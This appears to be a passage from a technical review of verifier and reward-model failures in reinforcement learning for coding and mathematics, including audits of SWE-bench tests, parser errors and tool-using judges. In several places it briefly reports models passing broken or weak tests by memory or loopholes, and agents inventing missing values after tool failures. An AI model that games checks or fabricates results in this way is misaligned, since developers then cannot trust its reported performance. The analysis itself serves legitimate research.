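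The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) found failures caused by the sandbox in about 16% of the early training attempts it audited for a coding model. Wrong environment variables, which are settings that programs read from the machine, also led to wrong verification results.

*iCoder-27B* (2026), a report on a model for industrial programming and chip design, describes both false failures and false passes. Infrastructure failures counted against the policy (the model being trained), so it learned from faults it hadn't caused. In the chip-design tasks, a testbench (a program that simulates a circuit and checks its behaviour) sometimes ended without reporting a result. The scoring software checked for a failure message, found none and recorded a pass.

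A similar false accept can occur when a script relies on a program's exit code, the number it returns to indicate whether it finished normally. The KAT-Coder report warns that such a script can approve an environment in which the intended tests never ran, because a test run that finds no tests may also finish without an error. The KAT-Coder developers therefore accept an environment only if the test run finds more than 90% of the expected tests and gives the same results when repeated.

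A sandbox fault does less damage to group-relative training if it affects every answer equally. *Beyond Final Code* (2025) found two tasks in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, in which all eight coding agents failed because the tests couldn't be set up or collected. A training group with such a fault would provide no training signal. A time-out that affects only one answer in the group does more damage because it makes that answer look worse than the others.

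### When the supplied tests are wrong

Tests written by people avoid some of these problems but have others. The original SWE-bench took its tasks and tests from the history of open-source projects. A model receives a description of a bug and the code from before the fix, and has to pass hidden tests, many of which the developers wrote for their own solution. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 of these tasks that experts screened for bad tests.

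For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six software engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution doesn't need. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention.

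One of the narrow tests, from the Python tool pylint, imports a function named "get_annotation". That name isn't in the task description, so a valid fix that uses a different name fails with an import error before any real test runs. In a task from the mathematics library SymPy, the developers had fixed three problems at once, and the tests cover all three although the description covers only one.

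The 59.4% covers only tasks OpenAI picked because its model often failed them. Bad tests are one reason for failing, so the figure isn't an estimate for the whole benchmark. It comes to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500, which is a minimum for the whole benchmark if the engineers judged those tasks correctly.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 of the 731 public tasks broken (27.4%). A separate review by five engineers per task found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. Both reviews covered only the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, so they would have missed any broken task that the filter did not flag.

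Some of these tasks have tests that are too weak, so an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers chose this low coverage as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example from seaborn, a Python charting library. The bug concerned missing values in either of two inputs, x and y, but the test covered only the case where both were missing, so a wrong fix passed.

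Models also pass many of the broken tasks. The best score on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, sound tasks can account for at most 70 of those points, so the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of these passes could be due to weak tests and others to memory. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task description left out, and the model recalled it from the software's release notes in its written reasoning. If such a test were used as a reward, it would favour a policy that remembers the original fix over one that solves the problem as described.

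Both audits examined benchmarks, but developers build training tasks in much the same way. The KAT-Coder developers, for example, took theirs mainly from real code changes and their accompanying tests. They rewrote each task description to include the names and interfaces that the tests rely on, which should remove many of the flaws OpenAI found. The audits show that these flaws are common in tests from this kind of source, but not how common they are in any particular training set.

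Some reward models depend on supplied tests that may not exist. Findeis and colleagues reran Themis, a tool-using reward model from Li and colleagues, and found that it agreed with the correct choices between 48.0% and 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing. Themis's code tool needs unit tests for each item, which ordinary preference datasets don't contain, so Themis called the tool and got nothing useful back. The missing tests can't fully explain the result, because Themis also did no better than chance on long factual answers, where unit tests don't matter. Findeis and colleagues say mistakes in their own setup may have contributed, so the result is weak evidence against Themis.

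### Correct results that the parser misreads

After the tests have run, a script called a parser reads the log to work out which ones passed. *UTBoost* (2025) found that SWE-bench's original parser had mistaken a sentence describing a test, "Tests altering of the primary key.", for the test's name. A corrected parser changed more than 54% of the test annotations in both SWE-bench Verified and the smaller SWE-bench Lite. It also exposed 79 wrong fixes in Verified and 64 in Lite that the benchmark had marked as passing. A test missing from the parser's list can't cause a fix to be rejected, which probably explains why these errors were false accepts.

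Parsers can also reject good code. *Beyond Final Code* describes a task in which all eight agents passed every test but SWE-bench marked them as unsuccessful. In *SWE-Cycle*, Guan, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared a fixed scoring script with a judge that runs the code and reads the raw logs. Nearly a third of the disagreements between the two came from failures in the evaluation pipeline. In one case from the search library Lucene, 108 tests passed but the script's parser misread the result.

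The best measurements of this fault come from mathematics, where the reward often comes from a short program with no language model in it. The program extracts the policy's final answer, tidies it up and compares it with a reference. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used checkers. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were right, but on average they accepted only 86% of the right answers. That figure fell to 78% on a harder dataset and to 47% for one checker on general science questions. A checker might, for example, fail to match 3 hours with 180 minutes.

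Rule-based checkers also got worse at recognizing right answers as the policy improved. Huang and colleagues attribute this to hard questions that only strong models can solve, whose answers are harder to match by rule. A checker that works well early in training could therefore reject more right answers later. When the researchers had a small language model recheck the rejected answers during training, the policy's average benchmark score rose by 2.3 points.

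*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same imbalance in a check of 500 answers, with 52 false rejects and no false accepts. One rejected answer was 0.028672, which exactly equals the reference answer of 448/15625.

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had two language models recheck 226,000 answers that a rule-based checker had marked wrong. Both models judged 87,000 of them (38.5%) to be right, and a manual check of 200 of these found only one mistake. This figure, often quoted as 38%, is the share of rejected answers that were right, so it doesn't measure how often the checker rejects a right answer. It also depends heavily on how many wrong answers the checker sees. If a checker sees 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and rejects 14 of the right ones and all the wrong ones, then 12% of its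 rejections are mistakes. With only 20 wrong answers, the same checker's figure would be 41%.

*TinyV* also tracked the errors during training on 5,000 difficult questions. On average, about 20% of the policy's answers were false rejects. Early in training, the checker found no correct answers for about 50% of the questions, while the language models found none for 35%. This means that for 15% of the questions, the policy had solved the problem at least once but got no credit.

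Many causes of wrong verdicts are trivial. In the preprint *Where the Verifier Fails*, independent researcher Xin (2026) rewrote reference answers without changing their meaning and gave them to four checkers. Each checker accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. For one checker, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, and often the only difference was a full stop or line break at the end. Two settings of the same software library disagreed on about half the answers. The test shows where the checkers are fragile, but its percentages don't measure how often they fail in training, because real models produce these variants less often than the test did.

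Xin also found that one checker systematically accepts some wrong answers because it treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than 0.01%. It accepted every answer that was off by one when the correct value was 10,000 or more, and rejected every such answer when the correct value was smaller. On a counting problem with an answer that large, a policy that always counts one too many would get full marks.

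### Verdicts that no one can read

Software also has to extract the judge's verdict from its output. Findeis and colleagues normally guide their judge with fixed questions, separate prompts for each tool and a required output format. To test whether this scaffolding mattered, they gave GPT-4o a code interpreter and web search without the scaffolding. The tools brought no notable improvement on any of the four datasets. With the long prompt, GPT-4o often stopped following the requested format once it had tools, so the software couldn't extract a preference for many pairs. This happened most on long factual answers and on general chat and safety questions. Findeis and colleagues think a better prompt might fix it.

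A benchmark can list unreadable verdicts in a separate column, but training software needs a rule for handling an answer when its verdict is unreadable. The same is true after a crash or a time-out.

### What score should a time-out get?

Suppose the policy gives eight answers, four right and four wrong, and the sandbox times out on one of the right ones. The simplest script records 0 for it. The group then has three 1s and five 0s, with a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of 0.484, so the right answer that timed out gets an advantage of

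(0 − 0.375) ÷ 0.484 = −0.77

The correct answer should have got +1, but training now makes it less likely, just as it does the wrong answers. If the software leaves the answer out of the group instead, it computes no advantage for that answer, which then has no direct effect on training.

| What happens to the timed-out answer | Its advantage | Other right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
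| Correct score of 1 | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Score of 0 | −0.77 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| Mean of the other seven | 0 | +1.23 | −0.93 |
| Left out | none | +1.15 | −0.87 |

Replacing a missing score with the mean gives that answer an advantage of zero, but *iCoder-27B* points out that it also shrinks the standard deviation and so inflates every other advantage. Compared with leaving out the unscored answers, the inflation is about 7% when one score in eight is missing and 41% when four are.

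A default of 0 does the most harm when the policy is doing well. If all eight answers are right, correct scores would produce no training signal, but one time-out scored as 0 gives that answer an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven +0.38 each. On a very hard question, the only right answer of the eight may be the one that times out. All the scores are then 0, and the policy learns nothing from a rare success.

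Some rewards go further and score an unreadable answer below a wrong one. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes a reproduction of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in which a right answer earns 2, a wrong one −1.5, and one that the parser can't read −2. This gives the policy a reason to write its answers clearly, which is sensible as long as the parser works. But if the parser fails on one of four right answers in a group of eight, that answer gets an advantage of −1.00, while the wrong answers get only −0.71. (The calculation ignores a separate reward for format.)

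Several recent training systems leave such cases out. *iCoder-27B* retries first. If it still can't judge an answer, it marks the answer with a value outside the normal range and excludes it from the group's statistics and the update. *ClawGym II* (2026) does the same with explicit sandbox failures, such as connection errors.

Leaving an answer out is right only if the policy didn't cause the failure. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026), which trains agents that run their own code, notes that the policy can trigger every kind of crash that the infrastructure can. Its software drops an attempt only when the server labels the failure as a server fault. If the policy actually caused the crash, a failure disappears from the group and the policy looks better than it is. If the server wrongly labels its own fault as the policy's, a good attempt counts as a failure. A script that records only "time-out"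 can't distinguish a median function that loops forever, which deserves a low score, from a correct one on an overloaded machine, which doesn't.

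## Do reward models learn to discount unreliable tools?

Unlike a scoring script that records every time-out as 0, a judge that reads the tool's output can, in principle, allow for a faulty tool by giving doubtful observations less weight than sound ones. Bayes' rule gives the size of the reduction, which depends on how often the tool errs.

### How much weight an observation deserves

Suppose a judge is 80% sure that an answer is right, and then a tool flags the answer as wrong. The tool flags 90% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. Out of 100 answers that the judge is 80% sure about, 80 are right and 20 are wrong, so the tool flags 8 right answers and 18 wrong ones. The chance that a flagged answer is right is 8 ÷ 26, or 31%, so the judge should change its verdict.

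Now suppose the tool flags 60% of wrong answers and 40% of right ones. It flags 32 right answers and 12 wrong ones. The judge's belief that a flagged answer is right should fall only to 32 ÷ 44, or 73%, so the verdict should stand.

The same calculation is shorter in odds:

new odds = old odds × (share of right answers flagged ÷ share of wrong answers flagged)

If the judge is 80% confident that an answer is right, the odds are 4 to 1, so it should change its verdict only if the tool is more than four times as likely to flag a wrong answer as a right one. A tool that is equally accurate on right and wrong answers would have to be more than 80% accurate. In general, a tool of this kind should change the judge's verdict only when the tool's accuracy is higher than the judge's confidence.

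The formula also applies to crashes and time-outs. If the sandbox crashes equally often on right and wrong programs, the ratio is 1 and the belief stays at 80%. But if 5% of right programs time out and 15% of wrong ones do, a time-out is weak evidence that the program is wrong, and the belief should fall to 57%, so ignoring every failure is not ideal either.

It also shows why copied web pages are dangerous. Four independent pages, each as informative as the 60/40 tool, would together lower the belief to 44% and reverse the verdict. If all four repeat one original, they should count as a single page and lower the belief only to 73%.

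A judge that ignores all tools has not learned to discount unreliable ones. It gets the 60/40 case right but the 90/10 case wrong, while a judge that follows all tools does the opposite. A test for discounting therefore has to give the judge outputs from both a reliable and an unreliable tool, then check whether it gives the unreliable one less weight.

### Themis: when the tool supplies the right answer

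Li and colleagues published the reward model Themis in October 2023. Although it is old, few systems have such a full account of how their developers prepared them for tool faults. Themis builds on Vicuna-7B, a small open language model. Its training set has 13,604 questions, each with a preferred answer, a rejected answer and a record of tool use. GPT-4 wrote the tool calls and the rationales, and people ran the tools and recorded the results.

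The training loss has several parts:

total loss = ranking loss + sum over tool calls (call loss + β × observation loss) + ω × rationale loss

The ranking loss is the standard one for preference pairs. The others are ordinary next-word losses, which train the model to write the tool call, the observation and the rationale. The switches β and ω are both 1 in the main version of Themis.

Setting β to 1 includes the observation loss, which trains the model to predict the text the tool returned, even though the tool supplies that text when the model is used. This raised average accuracy from 90.9% to 93.3% in the version trained on all the tools. Nearly all the gain came from questions that need a calendar call and then a weather call, where accuracy rose from 73.5% to 99.3%. On translation and Wikipedia lookups, the model did slightly better without the observation loss.

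A model that has learned what normal outputs look like might spot abnormal ones more easily, but no term in the loss trains it to give unlikely observations less weight.

The training data matters more than the loss here. For the weather questions, Li and colleagues took the right answer from the weather tool itself and altered it to make the wrong one. They built the calendar questions similarly. Apart from any deliberate faults, the tool therefore never contradicted a right answer. In the Bayes calculation, if a tool never flags right answers, any flag reduces the judge's belief that the answer is right to zero, even from 99%. The best strategy on this data is to trust the tool completely, and Themis scored 100% on both kinds of question.

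As one of two safeguards, Li and colleagues blanked out 1% of the observations at random during training, to imitate a service that is down. That comes to about 136 examples in each pass through the data, if each example has one observation. Because the blanks are random and the labels stay the same, an empty observation carries no information about the answer. This gives the model a reason to judge on other grounds, as it should when an outage is random.

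They also put deliberately noisy examples into the training data, but don't report how many. The one example they print is a Wikipedia search that failed with an error message. If the others are like it, both safeguards prepare the model only for visible errors. To learn about silent errors, the model would need examples in which the tool returns a believable but false result and the label is still correct.

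### The swap test

Li and colleagues also tested whether Themis's scores depend on what the tools return. They took cases that Themis had judged correctly and changed the tool output. For one question, about the weather in New York on 24 June 2023, the right answer and the weather record were both "Sunny". They changed the record to "Raining" and counted "Sunny" as the wrong answer. They report "only a marginal decrease in accuracy", which means Themis usually scored answers by the falsified record, but they don't give a rate or a number of cases.

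They counted this as a success because they wanted to know whether Themis used its tools at all. They had reason to doubt it, because a reward model trained on the same data without tools picked the right weather answer 86% of the time, even though it had no access to weather records. It probably relied on clues in the wording or numbers of the wrong answers. A model relying on such clues would have kept preferring "Sunny" after the swap, and Themis mostly didn't.

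The swap is a fair test of tool use. But if a weather service returned the record for the wrong day, Themis would receive the same input and reject a correct answer. A high score on this test therefore also means that silent tool errors can easily mislead Themis.

The result also doesn't show that Themis relies too much on its tools. A language model has little information about the weather on a particular day, and the weather tool was always right in Themis's training data, so following the record was reasonable. A more informative test would have a tool return a false result about something the model can get right without it. For example, Themis correctly scored an answer about CERN's discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012 after a search confirmed the date. If the search had returned 2002 instead, the score would have shown how Themis weighs a tool's output against what it learned in training.

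In an appendix, Li and colleagues say that writing a rationale helps Themis reason independently and avoid undue influence from biased tool outputs. This claim seems to conflict with the swap test, and their evidence for it is two examples they chose themselves.

In one example, the question is what people call the Chinese writing system, and the answer given is "Standard Mandarin". The Wikipedia search returns only an error message. The rationale points out that Mandarin is a spoken language and that the failed search doesn't change this. The reasoning is good, but the search returned no claim that the model could have wrongly believed. The example also omits the final score, which in Themis can contradict the rationale.

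In the other example, the question is why the fight-or-flight response is our defence mechanism when staying calm might work better. Themis sent Google an empty query and got back a dictionary entry for the word "none". In its rationale, it called the results unhelpful, then marked the answer down for not addressing the question. There was no error message this time, but the entry was so clearly irrelevant that it was unlikely to mislead anyone.

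These examples and the swap test both fit a model that ignores useless outputs and follows believable ones, which is roughly what Themis's training would produce. They don't show that Themis can discount a believable false output. Li and colleagues also trained a version without the rationale loss, and its accuracy was 4 points lower, mostly because it did worse on questions that chain two tools. This shows that rationales help when the tools work.

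One result suggests that Themis didn't weigh its tools well. Extra information should never make an ideal judge worse on average, because the judge can always ignore it. On the Google Search questions, though, the version of Themis trained on all the tools scored 64.9%, while the same base model without tools scored 72.4%. There were only 134 of these questions, so the gap is ten answers, and Themis did beat the tool-free model when it trained on search alone. Li and colleagues blame the varied sources of the search data, much of it from Reddit. (Findeis and colleagues' failed rerun of Themis doesn't settle the matter.)

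### TIR-Judge: a tenth of the reward for recovering

Themis learned from recorded examples. TIR-Judge, the code-running judge that Xu and colleagues published in October 2025, also learns by trial and error. It can run Python up to three times before it gives a verdict. The training software then compares the verdict with a known label and computes

reward = C × (0.1 + 0.9 × V)

C is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. V is 1 only if the output has the right format, every block of code ran without an error, and the judge stayed within three calls.

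| Verdict | Code | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Ran without errors | 1 |
| Right | Raised an error | 0.1 |
| Wrong | Ran without errors | 0 |
| Wrong | Raised an error | 0 |

A judge handles a visible error well when it disregards a crash in its code and reaches the right verdict by reasoning. It receives a reward of 0.1 for doing so.

The group-relative advantage makes this worse. Xu and colleagues sample eight judgements for each prompt. Say four are right with clean code, one is right after an error, and three are wrong. The clean ones get an advantage of +1.00, the recovered one −0.84 and the wrong ones −1.05. Training therefore discourages the recovery almost as strongly as it discourages a wrong verdict. Even one clean, right verdict among the eight is enough to make the recovered one's advantage negative. (These groups are invented, but the reward formula and the group size are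 Xu and colleagues' own.)

The rule is sensible in that it encourages the judge to write code that works, and many code errors are the judge's own fault. The untrained model with the same tool had a syntax error rate of 4.95%, compared with 1.20% for the version of TIR-Judge trained without a teacher model. But the formula treats an error caused by a missing library or an overloaded sandbox the same way as one caused by a typo.

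Between rounds of reinforcement learning, Xu and colleagues fine-tune this version of the judge on its own best runs. They keep only runs with the correct verdict, the correct format and no interpreter errors. If several runs for a prompt qualify, they keep one, preferring the shortest or the one with the fewest tool calls. The fine-tuning data therefore contains no examples of recovering from an interpreter error, and probably few of checking a result twice, because a second check makes a run longer.

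The software also passes only the last line of each error to the judge. When a simple assertion fails in Python, that line is just "AssertionError". If the judge tests a median function with one wrong expected value and several correct ones, the error shows that a test failed but not which one. This makes it harder for the judge to tell whether the function or the test is wrong.

To stop the judge from memorising tool outputs, Xu and colleagues mask them when computing the loss, so training doesn't push the judge to predict them. Themis's observation loss does the opposite. The masked outputs are still in the judge's input, and it can base its verdict on them, so masking alone doesn't make it discount unreliable ones.

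The training mainly teaches the judge to avoid visible errors and includes nothing specific to silent ones. If the code runs but counts the wrong letter, V is still 1, and the reward depends only on whether the verdict is right. A judge that relies on a false output but reaches the right verdict by luck gets the full reward.

Parts of this recipe are still in use. *ModalSearcher* (2026) also discards runs with failed tool calls before fine-tuning and masks tool outputs. *Rufus-Air* gives a positive reward only after at least two successful tool calls, and any call that runs counts as successful. Both train question-answering search agents rather than judges.

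### Why reliable tools don't teach distrust

If a judge trains with a tool that never errs, only verdicts that agree with the tool are correct and rewarded. Training will then remove any habit of doubting the tool, including caution the judge learned earlier that would be useful elsewhere.

A small error rate hardly changes this. If the tool is right 99% of the time, the judge should overrule it only when more than 99% sure of its own view. A judge that always follows this tool is right 99% of the time, so learning when to overrule it can raise the judge's accuracy by at most one percentage point.

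A judge that follows its tool can become less accurate when the tool changes. Suppose the judge is right 80% of the time without a tool, and its developers connect it to a search service that is right only 70% of the time. If the judge keeps following the tool, its accuracy drops to 70%, which is worse than using no tool.

TIR-Judge uses a Python interpreter, which almost always runs code correctly. When the output is misleading, the usual cause is that the judge wrote the wrong code. Training can reduce the resulting wrong verdicts by making the judge better at programming, but this is a different skill from discounting unreliable tools, and it won't help the judge with a stale web page.

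### Is a reward for right verdicts enough?

One objection to this argument is that TIR-Judge's reward already penalizes misplaced trust. A judge that relies on a false tool output and reaches the wrong verdict gets 0, while one that rejects the output and reaches the right verdict gets up to 1. Given enough cases, the judge should learn how far to trust each tool without specific training to do so.

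Some of Xu and colleagues' results support this. When they gave the untrained 8-billion-parameter model a code interpreter, its accuracy at scoring single answers on IFBench, an instruction-following benchmark, fell from 55.9% to 27.1%. After reinforcement learning, the same model with the same tool reached 66.8%. Rewarding correct verdicts can therefore repair bad tool use. But the improvement could come from better code, better formatting or better judgement of the tool's outputs, and the experiment doesn't separate these.

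The reply is correct in principle, but it depends on conditions that are easy to miss. The most basic is that the tool must return false outputs during training about as often as it will once the judge is in use. That rate can change even within one project. *Rufus-Air*, for example, trains its agent with a cheaper search service than the one it uses for evaluation.

To learn to discount false tool outputs, the judge also has to disregard them at least occasionally during training. If all eight judgements in a group follow a false output, all eight earn 0 and Xu and colleagues' algorithm drops the prompt, so the judge learns nothing from it. If the judge disregards the output 5% of the time, about 34% of groups will include at least one judgement that does so. If it disregards the output 1% of the time, only about 8% will.

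The label must also not depend on the same faulty source. Themis's weather labels came from the weather tool, so a judge that correctly doubted a faulty record would have lost reward. For TIR-Judge, an automatic checker labelled the computer-generated maths answers, and Huang and colleagues found that such checkers reject many correct answers.

Labels from another language model carry a similar risk. In *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents*, Fan, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model to assess the full record of an agent's tool use. An open model, GPT-OSS-120B, generated the training critiques and scores from these records. If GPT-OSS-120B treated a false search result as true, the reward model would learn to do the same.

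If a false weather record looks exactly like a true one, even training with good labels can't teach the judge to tell them apart. The judge can only learn how often the tool is wrong, either overall or for a certain kind of question, and lower its trust to match. That would still be useful, because the ideal judge does no more than this when it keeps its verdict after the 60/40 tool disagrees.

Neither Themis nor TIR-Judge meets these conditions for silent errors, judging by their developers' descriptions of the training. The reply is therefore a good argument for training judges with realistic faults and independent labels, but it gives little reason to think that these two models learned to discount unreliable tools.

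### What other tool-using models do with false outputs

In *ToolGate*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that answers questions about images using tools such as text recognition and object detection. They made the agent choose an answer just before and just after each tool call. Of 15,782 calls, 11.8% turned a wrong answer into a right one, and 9.9% turned a right answer into a wrong one.

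To find out why calls did harm, they had a vision-language model check 1,000 sampled tool outputs against the images, and it judged 802 of them checkable. In 309 cases, the agent had the right answer and the tool output was wrong. The agent then switched to a wrong answer in 43 of those cases (13.9%).

This figure is rough, because two runs of Liu and colleagues' automatic annotation disagreed on 35% of the rows about whether the output was checkable or correct. Some of the 43 answers might have changed even if the output had been correct. The other 266 cases don't prove that the wrong outputs were discounted, because a wrong output about one part of an image may have no bearing on the question.

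In a cleaner, controlled experiment, they gave the agent photographs with an object known to be present, each with a made-up detector report. With a report that the detector had found the object, the agent put the probability that the object was visible at 0.993 on average. With a report that the detector had found nothing, the average fell to 0.142. A prompt telling the agent to distrust tool outputs that contradict what it sees raised this only to 0.461.

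If the agent updates by Bayes' rule and assumes that the detector errs equally often in both directions, these figures imply that it treats the detector as about 97% accurate, or about 92% with the sceptical prompt. Both estimates are approximate because they use averages over many images. Whether 97% is too high depends on the detector's real accuracy. The experiment does show that one sentence of tool output can outweigh evidence the agent can check for itself, and that a warning only partly corrects this.

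The warning is also a crude substitute for discounting unreliable tools, because it applies whenever a tool's output contradicts the agent's own judgment, however reliable the tool is. An agent that followed it fully would keep its own mistakes even when a very accurate tool's output contradicted them.

Liu and colleagues concluded that it may be safer to stop a bad output from reaching the agent than to rely on the agent to discount it. Their system, ToolGate, is a small classifier that reads the agent's work so far and blocks tool calls that look unlikely to help. It cut the average number of calls per question from 2.73 to 1.02. Depending on the model, token costs fell to between 64% and 69% of the original, with little change in accuracy. ToolGate acts before the tool runs, so it can make a false output less likely to reach the agent, but it can't recognise one.

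Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of tool fault in *AgentNoiseBench*. They added noise to existing tests of agents that carry out tasks, such as customer service, or search for answers. A language model generated the noise, following instructions they had tuned to do as much damage as possible to OpenAI's o3 while leaving each task solvable. Accuracy fell by 20.8% on average across the models, a figure that includes noise in the user's messages as well as in the tools. Everyday faults might reduce accuracy less, because nobody has tuned them to do damage.

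| Tool fault | Visible or silent? | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| The call fails | Visible | The worst of the five, with an average score of 0.31 |
| Part of the output is missing | Either | Relatively mild |
| The output contains false information | Silent | Less harmful than a failed call |
| The output contains misleading content | Silent | Less harmful than a failed call |
| The output contains a lot of irrelevant text | Silent | Relatively mild |

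A visible fault did the most harm, even though Kraishan's agents noticed explicit errors far more often than plausible wrong values. This is because noticing a failure doesn't replace the missing information. An agent that can't look up a customer's booking can't change it, even if it understands the error message. Some agents also invent the missing value, as *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) describes.

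A judge is often in a better position after a failed call, because it can still read the answer and fall back on its own knowledge. Silent faults may well be more dangerous for a judge, so the ranking in the table shouldn't be applied to reward models.

Models that reason at length before they act were less robust than the others in most of Wang and colleagues' scenarios, which is a more worrying result for judges. On search questions, noise lowered Qwen3-Max's accuracy from 49% to 33% with reasoning on, and from 31% to 24% with it off. It still did better with reasoning, but it lost a larger share of its accuracy. Wang and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that the models often mistook the noise for an important signal and built an elaborate argument around it.

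Wang and colleagues think this happens because developers train these models on carefully cleaned data. Their explanation fits the argument about reliable tools, but they didn't test it by training a model on noisy data. If they are right, there is also less reason to share Li and colleagues' hope for written rationales, since a longer rationale gives a model more room to explain away a false output.

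### Newer methods that reward reliance

Some recent work treats too little trust in tools as the main problem. *ToolFailBench* (2026), a test of tool use, includes tasks that require data only the tool has, such as live prices. An answer that ignores or contradicts the tool's output gets the rubric's lowest score for faithfulness. As in the swap test, following the tool counts as success. That makes sense for live prices from a working tool, but a model trained on such a score would also learn to repeat a false price.

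*Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents* (2026) builds this preference into training. It rewards a search agent for letting retrieved evidence change what it does next, and treats searching merely to confirm a guess as a fault. A model that only looks for confirmation does get little from a search, and Deng and colleagues' fact-checkers kept their verdicts even after the evidence was gone. But the reward is for using evidence, whether or not the agent has judged its reliability, so it could make a model easier to mislead unless something else in the training penalises belief in bad pages.

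*Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable* (2026) comes closer to discounting. It estimates how reliable the agent's conclusion is with and without the retrieved evidence. It then rewards the search if the evidence raised the estimate and penalises it if the evidence lowered the estimate, so a search that returns useless pages earns nothing.

The difficulty with this scheme is its reliability estimate, which a false page could raise by agreeing with the agent's guess and a true page could lower by contradicting it. In the opening example, the judge gave the answer an 80% chance of being right, and after the 90/10 tool flagged it, the judge should give it a 69% chance of being wrong. The verdict has improved, but the judge's confidence in its verdict has dropped by 11 points. If the reliability estimate tracks confidence, the scheme would penalise a search that corrected a mistake.

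### Can judges spot a bad output when asked?

A judge must notice that an observation looks wrong before it can discount it for that reason. *SynthTools* (2025) tested this ability in a judge that checks simulated tools. Given a tool's specification, a call and the response, the judge correctly identified whether the response was right or wrong in 680 of 698 cases (97%).

That is a good result, but the task is easier than a reward model's. Many of the cases were deliberate mismatches between the call and the response, such as a wrong status code, which the judge could find by comparing the two with the specification. Checking whether it rained in New York on 24 June would need a second source. The judge was also asked to find errors, whereas a reward model is asked to score an answer and has to check the tool's output without being prompted to.

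Judges did much worse in *Time to REFLECT* (2026), which tested whether they could assess the work of research agents. The best judge, GPT-5.3-codex, reached 54.5% accuracy on the agents' tool use, and no judge scored above 45.7% on the agents' reasoning. Several of the strongest models detected errors in the structure of a tool call fairly easily, but had much more trouble with failures of groundedness and faithfulness, where the agent's claims don't match its evidence.

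These judges read another model's tool outputs instead of calling tools themselves, so the test doesn't directly measure whether they discount unreliable tools. But a reward model that searches the web has to compare claims with pages in the same way every time it scores an answer.

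## How much random verdict error can reinforcement learning tolerate?

Reinforcement learning can still work when many verdicts are wrong, if the errors are random. The evidence comes from mathematical analysis and from experiments in which researchers deliberately flipped correct rewards. None of the experiments involved a reward model that uses tools, so their relevance depends on how closely tool errors resemble random flips.

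### The gap between right and wrong answers

Suppose the reward is 1 for an answer judged right and 0 for one judged wrong. Let a be the false-accept rate (the share of wrong answers that get a 1) and b the false-reject rate (the share of right answers that get a 0). Then

average reward for a wrong answer = a

average reward for a right answer = 1 − b

gap = 1 − a − b

Cai and colleagues write the same result as a single line, in which the true reward is 1 or 0:

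expected reward = a + (1 − a − b) × true reward

Group-relative training subtracts the group's mean score, which cancels the constant a. The gap remains, and statisticians know it as Youden's index.

Training favours right answers if they score higher on average than wrong ones, and favours wrong answers if they score lower. If the two averages are equal, the verdict carries no information about correctness, and the updates push the policy in random directions.

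The gap can stay positive even when the error rate is high. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites a test of AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics. The model accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones, which gives a gap of 0.59.

Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for the gap. If only 5% of the policy's answers are right, a checker that rejects everything is 95% accurate, but its gap is zero.

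Random time-outs are fairly harmless by this measure. If a share t of calls time out and the software scores them all as 0, both averages shrink by the same factor and the gap becomes (1 − t) × (1 − a − b). With 5% time-outs, a gap of 0.80 falls to 0.76. Random time-outs can't make a positive gap zero or negative unless every call fails.

### What dividing by the standard deviation changes

Group-relative training also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. In a large group, the average advantage of a right answer then exceeds that of a wrong one by

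gap ÷ σ, where σ = √(q × (1 − q))

and q is the share of all answers that get a 1.

Because of this division, noise doesn't make the updates smaller. If a coin toss decided every verdict, the advantages in a group would be about as large as with error-free verdicts, but unrelated to correctness.

The division also makes errors more harmful when the policy is nearly always right. Suppose 990 of 1,000 answers are right, and the checker wrongly rejects 10% of right answers but never accepts a wrong one. It then gives zero reward to 99 right answers and 10 wrong ones, so 91% of the zeros are mistakes. Because zeros are rare, the division gives each one a large negative advantage.

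### Slower learning or a worse policy?

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed whether noise only slows training or also changes where it ends up. They treat each question as a bandit problem, named after slot machines. The policy has a few recurring ways of answering, some right and some wrong, and each update moves probability towards those that scored above average. Let p be the total probability of a wrong answer. With one right way and one wrong way of answering,

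rate of change of p = −η × (gap ÷ σ) × [p × (1 − p)]²

where η is the learning rate. Every other factor is positive, so the sign of the gap decides whether p falls or rises. With any positive gap, however small, p eventually falls to zero. With a negative gap it rises to one, and with a zero gap it stays put, apart from random drift. Noise therefore changes the rate of learning but not its "fate", as long as the gap is positive.

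Even with perfect rewards, if the policy never produces a right answer (p = 1), the last factor in the equation is zero and nothing changes, because there is no right answer to reward.

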